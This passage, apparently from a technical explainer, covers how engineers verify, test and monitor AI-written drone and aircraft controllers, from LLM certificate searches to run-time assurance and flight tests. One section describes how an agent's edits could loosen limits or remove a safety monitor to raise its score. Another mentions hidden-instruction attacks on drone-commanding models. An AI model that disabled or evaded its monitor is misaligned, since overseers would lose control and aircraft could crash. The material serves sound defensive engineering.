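| GPT-6 Astra | 38.5 | 0.02857 | 105.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38 | 0.02960 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.5 | 0.02986 | 102.0 |
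| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 0.04009 | 99.9 |
| Best standard classical method | 52 | 0.03388 | 105.2 |
| Classical certificate optimiser | 40 | 0.02862 | – |
| Hand-tuned controller | – | – | 126.9 |

The language models Astra and Sol beat the standard classical methods on every docking and pursuit run. But the classical methods chose their certificates by textbook rules, while the models could choose certificates that improved their scores. When the researchers gave a classical optimiser the same freedom, most of the lead disappeared. On docking, they found no detectable difference between the optimiser and either model. On pursuit, the optimiser beat Sol and trailed Astra by 0.2%, and a finer search with a textbook method later reached Astra's radius.

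On the nonlinear attitude problem, none of the four models detectably beat CMA-ES, the standard optimiser from the earlier example of tuning a training script. In those runs, the models wrote only about a fifth of the proposals. When Opus wrote all of them, its median rose to 115.7 degrees and one run reached 128.2, slightly better than the hand-tuned controller. The same change made Sol worse (93.7 degrees), because it kept supplying near-copies of one design. These results give little reason to prefer a language model where good classical methods exist, but they show that a language model can propose controllers without anyone having to trust it, because the checker decides whether to accept them.

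### Certifying during the search or afterwards

Searching on simulated performance alone and proving properties of the winning controller afterward would be simpler than certifying candidates during the search. Jain and colleagues tested this approach on docking, using random mutation and no language model. They ran two versions of the search, both of which ranked candidates by simulated cost. One version also reserved half of the places among the surviving candidates for certified ones.

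Each version produced 10,120 new candidates over 20 runs. Reserving places yielded 515 candidates with valid certificates, including some in every run, while the version without reserved places yielded none. Of the candidates from that second version, 9,399 passed a quick numerical check for stability, and the researchers used two classical methods to search for a new certificate for each. They found 2 in 3.7 hours of computing.

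The other 9,397 controllers may still be safe, since the methods checked only for quadratic certificates and a more flexible kind might have worked. But the search had moved towards gains for which no quadratic certificate seemed to cover both the starting positions and the speed limit. Even a standard textbook controller had such gains. It stayed within the speed limit in simulation, but the researchers could find no safety certificate for it.

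An engineer who will have to prove something about the final controller should therefore check for a proof inside the loop. Ranking controllers by guaranteed docking time instead of simulated cost also cut the median guarantee from 344 steps to 152. These results come from one problem and one mutation scheme, but the gap between 515 and 0 is too wide to be due to chance.

### What a correct proof leaves out

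For the faster height controller, with gains of 100 and 14, the counterpart of the certificate $W$ is $100e^2 + 14e\dot e + \dot e^2$. This function shrinks at a rate of 14 per second, and the proof is as sound as before. But the controller crashes the drone when there is a delay of 100 milliseconds, which the proof does not cover because its equations contain no delay.

The spacecraft proofs have similar gaps. The one-second time steps that upset the pursuit ranking also made some of the guarantees too optimistic. When the researchers re-examined 24 designs with a more exact time step, all of them kept some certificate, but the guaranteed radii of the six best pursuit designs grew by factors of 2.9 to 4.7. Those of the other six grew by a factor of at most 1.55.

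The proofs also depend on the hardware behaving as described. When Jain and colleagues halved the strength of one thruster, only 1 of 20 docking designs from a text-only version of Astra kept its certificate, while the classical designs kept theirs on every run. When Astra was told about the weak thruster, it recovered a guarantee of 38 steps in the four runs it completed. Real actuators can be unequal, as they were on one of the racing drones described earlier.

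Some omissions in the model can be repaired after the search. The docking model allows unlimited thrust. When the researchers added a thrust limit, 11 of 12 designs still had a certificate of convergence, but the certificate no longer covered the speed limit. All 24 designs tolerated some measurement noise, but the docking designs tolerated only about half a millimetre to a millimetre.

Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one the engineers wanted. To reduce the risk of a mismatch, each of the main designs has a second proof that its coefficients match the stated physics, time step and gains. People still have to read the theorem statement and decide whether that physics describes the vehicle.

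*Proof-Carrying Evolution* also leaves out most of what a coding agent might do. The language models chose numbers for a fixed formula and never wrote controller code. An agent that adds branches, filters or modes changes the controller's structure, and somebody would have to work out new certificate conditions. The problems also used spacecraft models, which have no airflow, gusts or stall.

### Why neural policies are harder to verify

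A linear controller applies the same formula to every input. Many neural networks are built from units that pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise. Such a network applies a different linear formula for each pattern of active units, which divides its input space into regions. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) counted 6.4 million regions in a network from an aerospace benchmark with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units. Just listing them took nearly 16 minutes on a 64-core processor.

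A network can also serve as the Lyapunov function. It is easy to train one to satisfy the conditions at many sampled states, but it can still violate them between samples, so it needs a proof over the whole region. Yarbrough and colleagues showed that deciding whether the conditions hold throughout the region is co-NP-complete for networks of this type. Anyone who finds a state that violates the conditions can confirm the violation quickly, but no known method can always rule out such states quickly.

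Verifiers avoid this problem by calculating bounds. Suppose the task is to prove that $x^2 - x + 0.3$ is positive for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Since $x^2$ is at least 0 and $-x$ is at least −1, the total is at least −0.7. This bound is too low to prove the claim, even though the true minimum is 0.05. Dividing the interval into 32 equal pieces and repeating the calculation on each gives a positive bound every time. This becomes impractical with more dimensions, because dividing the range of each of six state variables into 32 pieces produces over a billion boxes.

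In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how a leading verifier keeps the number of boxes down. It bounds the function with sloping planes, which fit more closely than constants, and splits only the boxes it can't yet decide. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. An engineer can give the verifier the controller, the aircraft's equations and the Lyapunov function as a single calculation.

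Larger systems and networks are still much harder to verify. Yarbrough and colleagues timed three verifiers on finished Lyapunov functions. For a pendulum with two state variables and a neural controller of 12 units, all three finished within 15 seconds. For a two-jointed arm with four state variables and four layers of 64 units, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck both timed out after an hour, while Hyperlyve, which splits the problem along the network's regions, took 143 seconds. A quadrotor is larger still, with at least twelve state variables: three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate.

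The test problems in this field are small. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a 2026 review, distinguishes checking a neural network alone from checking it together with the machine it controls, and lists scalability among the open challenges. *Closing the Loop* (2026) does the second, harder kind of check on nine benchmarks, with controllers such as a network with two layers of 25 units. It also approximates continuous motion with simple time steps, which can affect results. The aircraft in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) has six state variables, which describe its orientation and rotation but not its position or speed.

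An annual competition compares the verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The 2026 contest ranked 13 tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN won with 3,164 problems solved, and Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI write it.

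One network in the contest has 138 million parameters, far more than a flight controller needs, but the task is to check whether small changes to the pixels of one image can change its label. A control certificate has to hold across the whole range of flight states, and the contest's nine safety-certificate tasks have only two to six state variables. Another benchmark, for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, replaces the drone's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, so a proof would apply to that network rather than to the equations.

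The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and an early prototype gave 955. Rounding causes some disputes, because a state very close to the limit can break a rule in one program's arithmetic and satisfy it in another's. Ladner and colleagues held the software version constant to make such cases repeatable, but acknowledge that this doesn't show which answer is right. They eventually want tools to supply a proof whenever they report that a property holds, so that a separate checker can confirm the proof, as Lean does for the spacecraft designs.

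Training a network with its proof in mind makes the proof easier, much as it did in the docking search. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) trained a controller for a quadrotor model with ten state variables, along with a certificate that neighbouring flight paths converge. Training took under ten minutes and produced a verified region of states. Networks that an agent has optimised only for their score lack this advantage, and engineers will have to rely on testing for most of them.

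### Reviewing and testing the code

The easiest check is to read the code. For example, Guo and colleagues print a simplified moon-landing program that corrects the lander's tilt in the upper and middle bands of height. In the lowest band it corrects speed and sideways position but not tilt, so a reviewer would ask whether the full version handles a craft that is leaning just before touchdown.

A reviewer should also check how the controller handles a failed sensor, because a proof that assumes every reading is an ordinary number does not cover that case. Faulty software often reports a missing reading as "not a number", and any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false. If the height reading became "not a number", the lander's program would skip its upper and middle bands and behave as if it were about to touch down.

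For timing, the slowest pass through the code matters more than the average. In the earlier example with a motor lag of 40 milliseconds, the faster height controller could tolerate 43 milliseconds of delay. If the drone already has a delay of 35 milliseconds, only 8 remain, which is four passes of a loop that runs 500 times a second. Commands that keep arriving that late would make the controller unstable. A simple neural network has an advantage here because it does the same amount of arithmetic on every pass, while a program written by an agent may contain a loop that usually ends quickly but occasionally takes longer.

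Tests on a desktop computer can also miss memory faults. Suppose an agent adds a list that stores 13 four-byte readings on every pass and never deletes any. The list grows by 26 kilobytes a second, which nobody would notice on a laptop, but it would fill a flight computer's 192 kilobytes of memory in about seven seconds.

Regression tests are stored cases that every new version must pass. They record old failures, so that an edit can't bring one back unnoticed. In *Test-Driven Agentic Framework for Reliable Robot Controller*, Tripathi, Akbarian Bafghi and Raissi (2026) made such tests part of the agent's loop. A language model wrote a program to steer a simulated ground robot around obstacles, and a second model used the failed tests to repair the code or improve the instructions. When GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the program, 45% of candidates passed every test, and each of the five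 runs had a passing program by the fifth attempt. With the older GPT-4o, getting a passing program took up to 15 attempts.

Tripathi and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as verified, which is too strong. The agent kept editing the code until it passed the agent's tests, so passing them is weak evidence of how a controller will behave in other situations. Engineers can reuse these tests to catch old faults, but they should judge the frozen version on tests the agent has not seen.

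The checking tools need regression tests too. After the reviewers of *Proof-Carrying Evolution* got a false proof past its audit, the team added a test that plants a false assumption and fails unless the audit rejects it. An automatic process also rebuilds and rechecks the certificates whenever the software changes.

### Searching for rare failures

Random simulated flights are a poor way to find a rare fault. If a controller fails on a fraction $p$ of flights, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ flights is $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 flights without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that $p$ is below one in a million would take about three million flights without a failure, and the result would still apply only to the simulator and to flight conditions sampled in the same way.

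Engineers therefore turn an optimiser against the controller, a method they call falsification. They write the safety rule as a margin that becomes negative when the aircraft breaks the rule. For a ceiling at height $c$, the margin is

$$m = \min_t \big(c - h(t)\big)$$

where $h(t)$ is the drone's height. The optimiser then varies gusts, commands, sensor errors or starting positions to make $m$ as small as possible. Every flight shows how close the drone came to failure, so the search can work towards one even while all its flights are still safe.

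With the original gains of 4 and 1, the height controller overshoots by 89 cm on a single two-metre climb. An optimiser that can move the target height anywhere within the same two metres can cause a larger overshoot. If it switches the target between top and bottom every 1.6 seconds, in time with the drone's own oscillation, the overshoot builds up to about 1.6 metres. An engineer who tested only single climbs would underestimate the worst overshoot. With $k_d$ raised to 2.8, a single climb overshoots by 9.2 cm, and the same attack increases that only to 9.6 cm.

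*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches for failures in a neural network that holds a magnet in the air. The method learns a model of the system and then computes the command signal most likely to break one of three rules about following a target. Such methods help most with neural policies, for which a proof is often infeasible. But a search that finds no failure does not prove that the controller is safe, because the optimiser may have been weak or may never have varied the condition that matters.

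Engineers can replay each failure, add it to the regression tests and check whether the simulator was realistic when the failure occurred. If they send it back to the agent for repair, the agent produces a new version of the controller, and the proofs and tests have to start again.

### The flight computer on the bench

The last ground test is a hardware-in-the-loop run, with the frozen code on the real flight computer. It is the first test of the program that will fly. Converting a controller for a small processor can change it, for example by storing network weights with fewer digits, so a proof or test of the original may no longer apply. Engineers can feed both versions the same recorded flights and compare their commands. They also time the controller's slowest pass while the computer is handling its radio, logging and sensors.

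On the bench, engineers can deliberately freeze a sensor reading, cut the radio link, lower the simulated battery voltage or restart the computer mid-flight. They can also replay the worst cases from the failure search, since the extra delay of real hardware may turn a near miss into a crash.

The motion on the bench still comes from a simulator, so any error in the simulator's physics remains. The motors are also off, so a bench test would have missed the propeller vibration that pushed the accelerometer past its limit on the racing drones described earlier.

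## Limits enforced on board during flight

A controller can pass every check on the ground and still meet a gust, a weak battery or a combination of conditions that nobody tested. Engineers can prepare for this with run-time assurance, in which an independent on-board monitor overrides the controller before the aircraft leaves a safe region. The untrusted controller, which may be an agent's program, a neural network or a human pilot, sends each command to the monitor, which checks whether the aircraft could still stay safe after carrying it out. If not, a switch replaces the command with one from a backup controller, which is usually simple and thoroughly tested.

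Run-time assurance suits AI-written controllers because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a more complex controller doesn't make the monitor harder to verify, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when the controller changes. An agent could therefore supply a new controller every day while the monitor stayed the same. But engineers still need some confidence in the controller. Run-time assurance also adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against it where a simple controller would be enough.

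### Simplex and the pendulum

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) described an early version of this design, which they called Simplex, in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*. They wanted factories to be able to update software without stopping production. In one of their examples, a factory turned down a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the code had shut down the process and cost thousands of dollars.

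The usual protection against computer failure was to run the same program on several machines and take a majority vote. This didn't help with updates. If engineers updated one machine out of three, the other two outvoted it. If they updated two and the new version had a bug, the faulty output became the majority.

Simplex compares the programs' effects on the machine instead of their outputs. The old and new programs may give different commands, as long as both keep the machine within the same safety limits. If the new program exceeds those limits, the old, trusted one takes over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, which falls over without constant correction, much as a drone does. They invited audience members to edit the controller while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The edits could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

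Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

The monitor, its limits and the backup must all be outside the code the agent can edit, just as Jain and colleagues isolated their evaluator. Interventions usually lower a controller's score because they slow the aircraft or take it off course. An edit that loosens a limit or removes the monitor would therefore raise the score, and an ordinary search would keep it even if the agent had no harmful intention.

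The monitor also needs its own estimate of the aircraft's state. If the monitor relies on a height calculated by the agent's code, a bug in that code can disable both the code and the monitor.

During flight, file permissions are not enough to protect the monitor, because it may share a computer with the controller. In Simplex, the trusted safety program handles all communication with the rest of the system, possibly including the sensors and actuators, so it can shut out a faulty controller. Separate areas of memory keep programming faults from spreading. The safety program can also have higher priority on the processor, so it keeps running if the new controller enters an endless loop. Sha and colleagues also built a three-computer version that could tolerate an attacker with full administrator rights on one of the computers.

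### An altitude floor

If a drone must not descend below a certain height, a monitor has to intervene before the drone reaches that height, because the drone can't stop instantly. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that are within a limit now from states from which the vehicle can stay within it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is outside the safe region even though it hasn't hit the wall, because it can't stop in time.

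Take a drone descending at $v = 10$ m/s that can accelerate upward at $a = 5$ m/s² after overcoming gravity. It needs $v^2/(2a) = 10$ metres to stop. If the monitor and motors take $t = 0.2$ seconds to react, the drone falls another 2 metres first:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 2 + 10 = 12 \text{ m}$$

The monitor must therefore act by the time the drone is 12 metres above the floor. The distance grows quickly with speed:

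| Descent speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Height at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.2 m | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| 5 m/s | 1 m | 2.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 2 m | 10 m | 12 m |
| 20 m/s | 4 m | 40 m | 44 m |

The 12-metre figure applies only if the drone holds a steady speed during the delay. If the faulty controller is accelerating downward at 5 m/s², the drone reaches 11 m/s before the backup takes effect and needs 14.2 metres in all. A weak battery also increases the distance by reducing thrust. Most of the thrust goes into holding the drone up, so losing 10% of it cuts the upward acceleration from 5 to about 3.5 m/s² and raises the original 12 metres to about 16. With both problems, the drone needs about 19 metres. Engineers have to decide which of these cases the monitor should cover.

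Engineers can calculate the whole safe region in advance when height and speed are the only variables, but this becomes impractical for an aircraft with many state variables. Instead, the flight computer can repeatedly simulate what would happen if the backup took over, and switch to the backup before the predicted path breaks a limit. The prediction depends on an accurate model and becomes less reliable the further ahead it extends.

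The forecast also has to end somewhere safe. A drone can stop and hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its recovery might end in a circle clear of obstacles. With this method, if the backup fails to find a safe path, the aircraft can follow the last one it found.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A switch lets every command through until the aircraft reaches the boundary, then hands over full control to the backup. A control barrier function allows a gentler intervention, in which a filter changes the controller's command as little as possible. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Every command $u$ must then satisfy

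$$\dot h(x,u) + \alpha\big(h(x)\big) \geq 0$$

where $\alpha$ is zero at the edge and increases with $h$. In words, the safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as the aircraft approaches the edge, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the controller's own command, $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_u \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2$$

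For the altitude floor, leaving out the delay, a suitable function is the drone's height $z$ above the floor minus its braking distance:

$$h = z - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If $u$ is the upward acceleration and $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the condition becomes

$$u \geq a\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right)$$

With $\gamma$ set to 1 per second, a drone descending at 10 m/s has these limits:

| Height above the floor | Lowest acceleration the filter allows | What a switch does |
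|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 5 m/s² downward | Lets any command through |
| 20 m | Zero | Lets any command through |
| 15 m | 2.5 m/s² upward | Lets any command through |
| 10 m | 5 m/s² upward | Brakes fully |

The filter starts restricting the controller well before the switch would. A larger $\gamma$ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. Height alone would not work as the barrier function here, because thrust affects the drone's height only through its speed. The condition would then not include the thrust command, so the filter would have nothing to correct.

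Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a similar problem, a vehicle accelerating toward an obstacle. The filters acted more smoothly but were slightly more cautious. They also need more computing power, and it can be hard to find a barrier function that always leaves an acceptable command available. Engineers should provide a backup for when the calculation produces no answer.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, lets users run their own programs on a group of small wheeled robots. Checking each program for safety would take too long, so the laboratory instead uses a barrier filter that adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions. An unverified controller written by a coding agent poses a similar problem, though a wheeled robot can stop safely in more situations than an aircraft can.

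### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The same kind of protection already works for human pilots. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed from another aircraft for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took control, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues report that it recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

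Auto GCAS predicts the path the jet would follow if the recovery began immediately, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would hit the buffered terrain, the system takes over. On the F-16, it always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. Engineers can verify this fixed manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots accept it more readily because it matches their training, though a more elaborate system could calculate the best escape for each situation.

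The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance, though it seems backwards.

### Safety trips on the X-62A

The X-62A, the Air Force's modified F-16, had a safety monitor long before an AI flew it. According to The Air Current, the system dates from the late 1990s and checks more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The Air Force upgraded the jet's hardware and software for the AI work but left the safety trips unchanged.

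The AI also runs on separate equipment. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI*, Chris Cotting of the Air Force Test Pilot School calls the simulation and autonomy systems "completely independent" of the jet's own flight controls. If the AI breaks a limit, the simulation system disengages and the jet returns to normal F-16 controls. The pilot can also disconnect the AI at any time. Before the AI flights, the team ran tests to check that the new equipment hadn't broken this protection. Cotting said the team could change the software and fly twice in a day.

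Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every AI test flight had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16. This is good evidence for the method, but the jet had a specially trained pilot on board and a safety system that testers had used for two decades, and a new drone with a new monitor would have neither.

### A safety layer for language-model commands

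Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, describe a system in which a language model directs a drone and an ArduPilot or PX4 autopilot flies it. MAVLink is a standard message format for drones. They treat the model as an "untrusted commander". A server between the model and the autopilot checks every command, asks for confirmation of dangerous ones and keeps a log. The server also enforces its own geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area.

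No aircraft left the permitted area in 110 simulated trials that tested for geofence violations. If the trials were independent, the failure rate under those conditions is below about 2.7%, with 95% confidence. A trial can also end safely because the model refuses a forbidden instruction, so the result doesn't measure the geofence alone.

Checking only a command's format provides little protection, because a correctly formatted command can still send a drone to the wrong place. Ramos Silva and Burke cite a study of language models that control small devices, in which format checks alone stopped none of 138 attempts to exceed the model's permissions. Checks on permitted actions and ranges stopped all of them. They also stopped 78% of attempts to manipulate the model through hidden instructions, compared with 1% for format checks.

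A geofence can't protect a drone from faults in its own control loops. If an agent's edit to the attitude loop flips the drone over, the drone can crash in the middle of the permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe nested monitors, with separate checks on stability, guidance, waypoints and mission tasks. If an agent rewrites the inner loop, the drone needs a monitor at that level, even if it already has a safety layer for mission commands.

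### Whether a policy comes to depend on its monitor

Reinforcement learning can also use a monitor during training to prevent crashes, but the policy may then learn to rely on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 policies to find out how often this happens (*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, 2022). The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They repeated each set-up with ten random seeds and tested the finished policies with the monitor on and off.

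The table compares docking policies trained with PPO. All the monitors switched to a backup controller. Some used a safe region calculated in advance, while others simulated the path under the backup controller during flight. The penalty subtracted a small amount of reward each time the monitor intervened.

| Task and monitor | Penalty for interventions | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off |
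|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulated path | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D, simulated path | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulated path | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D, simulated path | Yes | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, region calculated in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D, region calculated in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes come to depend on the monitor, and that this is partly due to chance because the result varied with the random seed. A penalty made dependence less likely but didn't always prevent it. Policies trained with the region calculated in advance performed most consistently without the monitor.

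However, docking rates can hide a policy's dependence on the monitor. Policies trained with the precalculated region and no penalty docked almost as often with the monitor off as with it on, but they broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average flight. With the penalty, they broke one about once in 700 steps.

Policies became much more dependent on the monitor under one training method, which recorded the monitor's corrections as if the policies had chosen them. On the pendulum task, these policies lasted all 200 steps with the monitor on but only 65 on average with it off. They hadn't learned to make the corrections themselves because training had given them credit for the monitor's.

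The best overall results came from training without a monitor and penalising the policy for breaking a limit. This is a sensible starting point in simulation, where crashes damage nothing, but training with a monitor makes more sense when the learner controls real hardware.

Some dependence on the monitor may be acceptable if it will always be on board. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. The monitor makes longer waits possible, and a reward based on a Lyapunov function couldn't replace it. But with the waiting time fixed on a pendulum task, the monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps. On an aircraft, a policy that relied on its monitor this much would make an emergency system part of normal flight, and a monitor failure would leave the controller both unprotected and less able to fly. Engineers should therefore test the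 final candidate in simulation with the monitor off, as well as counting takeovers during the search.

### Needless interventions and unwritten limits

A monitor that intervenes too often interrupts the flight and can lose its users' trust. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To decide when the system should intervene, researchers asked pilots to dive toward the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds left before recovery would become impossible, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

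Limits that adapt to the situation can also reduce unnecessary interventions. In the altitude example, a monitor with a fixed 12-metre threshold would interrupt every gentle descent. One that accounts for speed would let the drone come within 0.3 metres of the floor at 1 m/s. Auto GCAS also has a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection. A wide margin is still reasonable on early flights, when losing a test point to an unnecessary intervention is better than risking the aircraft.

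Other limits are hard to write down. A minimum distance between two aircraft is easy to express as a formula, but "survey the right field" isn't, and a drone could survey the wrong field without breaking any limit. Even apparently simple rules have exceptions. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and nobody could work that out from the physics of a dive. On-board limits can cover the main causes of physical harm, but the monitor can enforce only the rules it has been given, so engineers can use tests to look for missing rules and exceptions.

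### Faulty sensors and awkward switches

A correct monitor can still respond wrongly if a sensor reading is wrong. If the altimeter in the earlier example reads 3 metres too high, the monitor acts at a true height of 9 metres instead of 12, and the drone crosses the floor at about 5.5 m/s. On a fighter, faulty navigation data could cause the backup system, Auto GCAS, to roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground.

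Engineers can add checks for missing signals and impossible values, compare independent sensors and increase the margin to allow for normal errors. They can also require a barrier function's condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. Auto GCAS doesn't activate when a system it relies on has failed, which prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears. An aircraft with no pilot needs another safe response, such as a backup that relies on different sensors.

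If the monitor returns control to a faulty controller as soon as the drone is back inside the boundary, the drone may immediately dive again. Control could then pass back and forth many times a second, wearing out the actuators and shaking the drone. A latched monitor avoids this by keeping the backup in control until the drone meets a separate condition, such as level flight. A barrier filter avoids abrupt switches altogether.

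The backup also has to take over from whatever state the untrusted controller leaves the aircraft in, so engineers should test switches from steep turns and dives as well as from level flight. When Simplex replaces one program with another, the new one first runs with its output disconnected until its calculations settle, and engineers can keep a backup running in the same way. Even a well-tested switch may feel alarming. Gray said that after a safety trip on the X-62A, things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve.

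### Other aircraft and states beyond recovery

A manoeuvre that avoids the ground may lead straight into another aircraft. Separate monitors can even command opposite actions, such as a climb and a descent. Developers can combine the monitors so that the system chooses only among escapes that avoid both dangers. This can produce better escapes, but it is more expensive and takes longer to develop. They can also keep the monitors separate and have the system deal with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft might then cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground. The industry standard ASTM F3269 allows for several backups, but Hobbs and colleagues describe the best way to combine them as an open research problem.

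The other aircraft's movements are also uncertain. If it can accelerate at 5 m/s² in any direction, it could be 10 metres from its predicted position after two seconds and 40 metres after four. A monitor that allows for every possible movement needs wide margins and intervenes more often. Sharing flight plans or keeping other traffic out of the test area reduces the uncertainty.

No backup can recover from every state. The example drone can't stay above the floor if it is descending at 10 m/s from a height of 8 metres. A monitor should normally keep it out of such states, but a strong gust or a failed motor could still force it into one. Engineers can test the backup with reduced thrust and strong disturbances, then shrink the safe region to match the results. If a collision becomes unavoidable, the controller can try to reduce the damage.

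Auto GCAS doesn't activate when the aircraft is flying too slowly or its wings meet the air at too steep an angle, because the recovery manoeuvre could cause a loss of control. The system must warn the pilot when it can't help because the aircraft is too slow.

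## Flight tests of AI controllers, step by step

No backup can recover an aircraft from every state, so engineers keep the first flights of a new controller far from dangerous states. They start with manoeuvres that they expect to be uneventful, predict the result of each, and move on to a harder manoeuvre only if the flight matches the prediction. This method, called the build-up approach, is much older than AI. Since 2022, test teams in the United States and Sweden have let learned policies fly full-size fighters with a human pilot on board.

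### Planning the first flights

When planning a flight test, testers first identify the hazards that the test itself creates and then place controls on the test to make an accident less likely, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Air Force Flight Test Center Test Safety Review Process*. The 412th Test Wing's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2023) is compulsory at Edwards Air Force Base in California, where the X-62A flies, and covers even the course projects of the Test Pilot School.

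*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a proposed test in which a neural network flies in a two-aircraft formation. Engineers use the method in the paper's title to examine how each command in the system could cause harm. A command can be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or too long or short. For the command that disconnects the network, engineers would have to consider a pilot pressing the switch too late or pressing it by mistake in a steep turn.

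Under the plan for that test, human pilots fly the aircraft to the test range and home again. The network has control only in between, and there is no opponent. The team plans and simulates every scenario before flying it, and scripts some of them. The crews leave enough room for a safety pilot in either aircraft to recover if a test breaks a limit.

The aircraft has to fly with the frozen software version that passed the ground tests. Flight-test slides from EAA (2023), an association of amateur aircraft builders and pilots, state this as a rule against changing the aircraft on the day of the flight. Teams that fly AI agents often break that rule, and fast changes are a large part of what they advertise.

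### Why the prediction matters

Engineers write down stop criteria before the flight. Some are fixed limits, such as a minimum altitude. Others depend on how closely the flight matches the simulation's predictions, so they can end a test series while the aircraft is still flying well.

The height controller shows why step-by-step flight tests are useful. Suppose its simulation leaves out the real drone's 100-millisecond delay. The engineers don't know this and test faster and faster versions of the controller, keeping the damping ratio at 0.7 and commanding a one-metre climb each time.

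| Natural frequency | Gains ($k_p$, $k_d$) | Overshoot in simulation | Overshoot on the real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rad/s | 4, 2.8 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 rad/s | 16, 5.6 | 5% | 8% |
| 6 rad/s | 36, 8.4 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 rad/s | 100, 14 | 5% | Growing oscillation, then a crash |

If the engineers have agreed to stop when the overshoot is more than two percentage points from the prediction, they stop at the second test, look for the cause and find the delay. They don't have to recognise the danger by eye, which would be hard because an overshoot of 8% looks harmless. If they only check that the drone stays in the air, it passes three tests and crashes on the fourth.

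The gentlest test matched its prediction perfectly even though the simulation was wrong. Gentle tests protect the aircraft but reveal little about later conditions, so engineers need the intermediate steps. They would have missed both warnings if they had jumped from 2 to 10 radians a second.

### ACE on the X-62A, 2022 to 2023

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began with the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials, whose scoring rewarded head-on gun attacks. DARPA originally planned to fly the agents next on small-scale aircraft, but it dropped that phase and went straight to the X-62A. This saved a year or more, according to ACE's programme manager, Ryan Hefron. Skipping such a large step was defensible mainly because the jet carried a safety pilot and the automatic safety trips described in the previous section.

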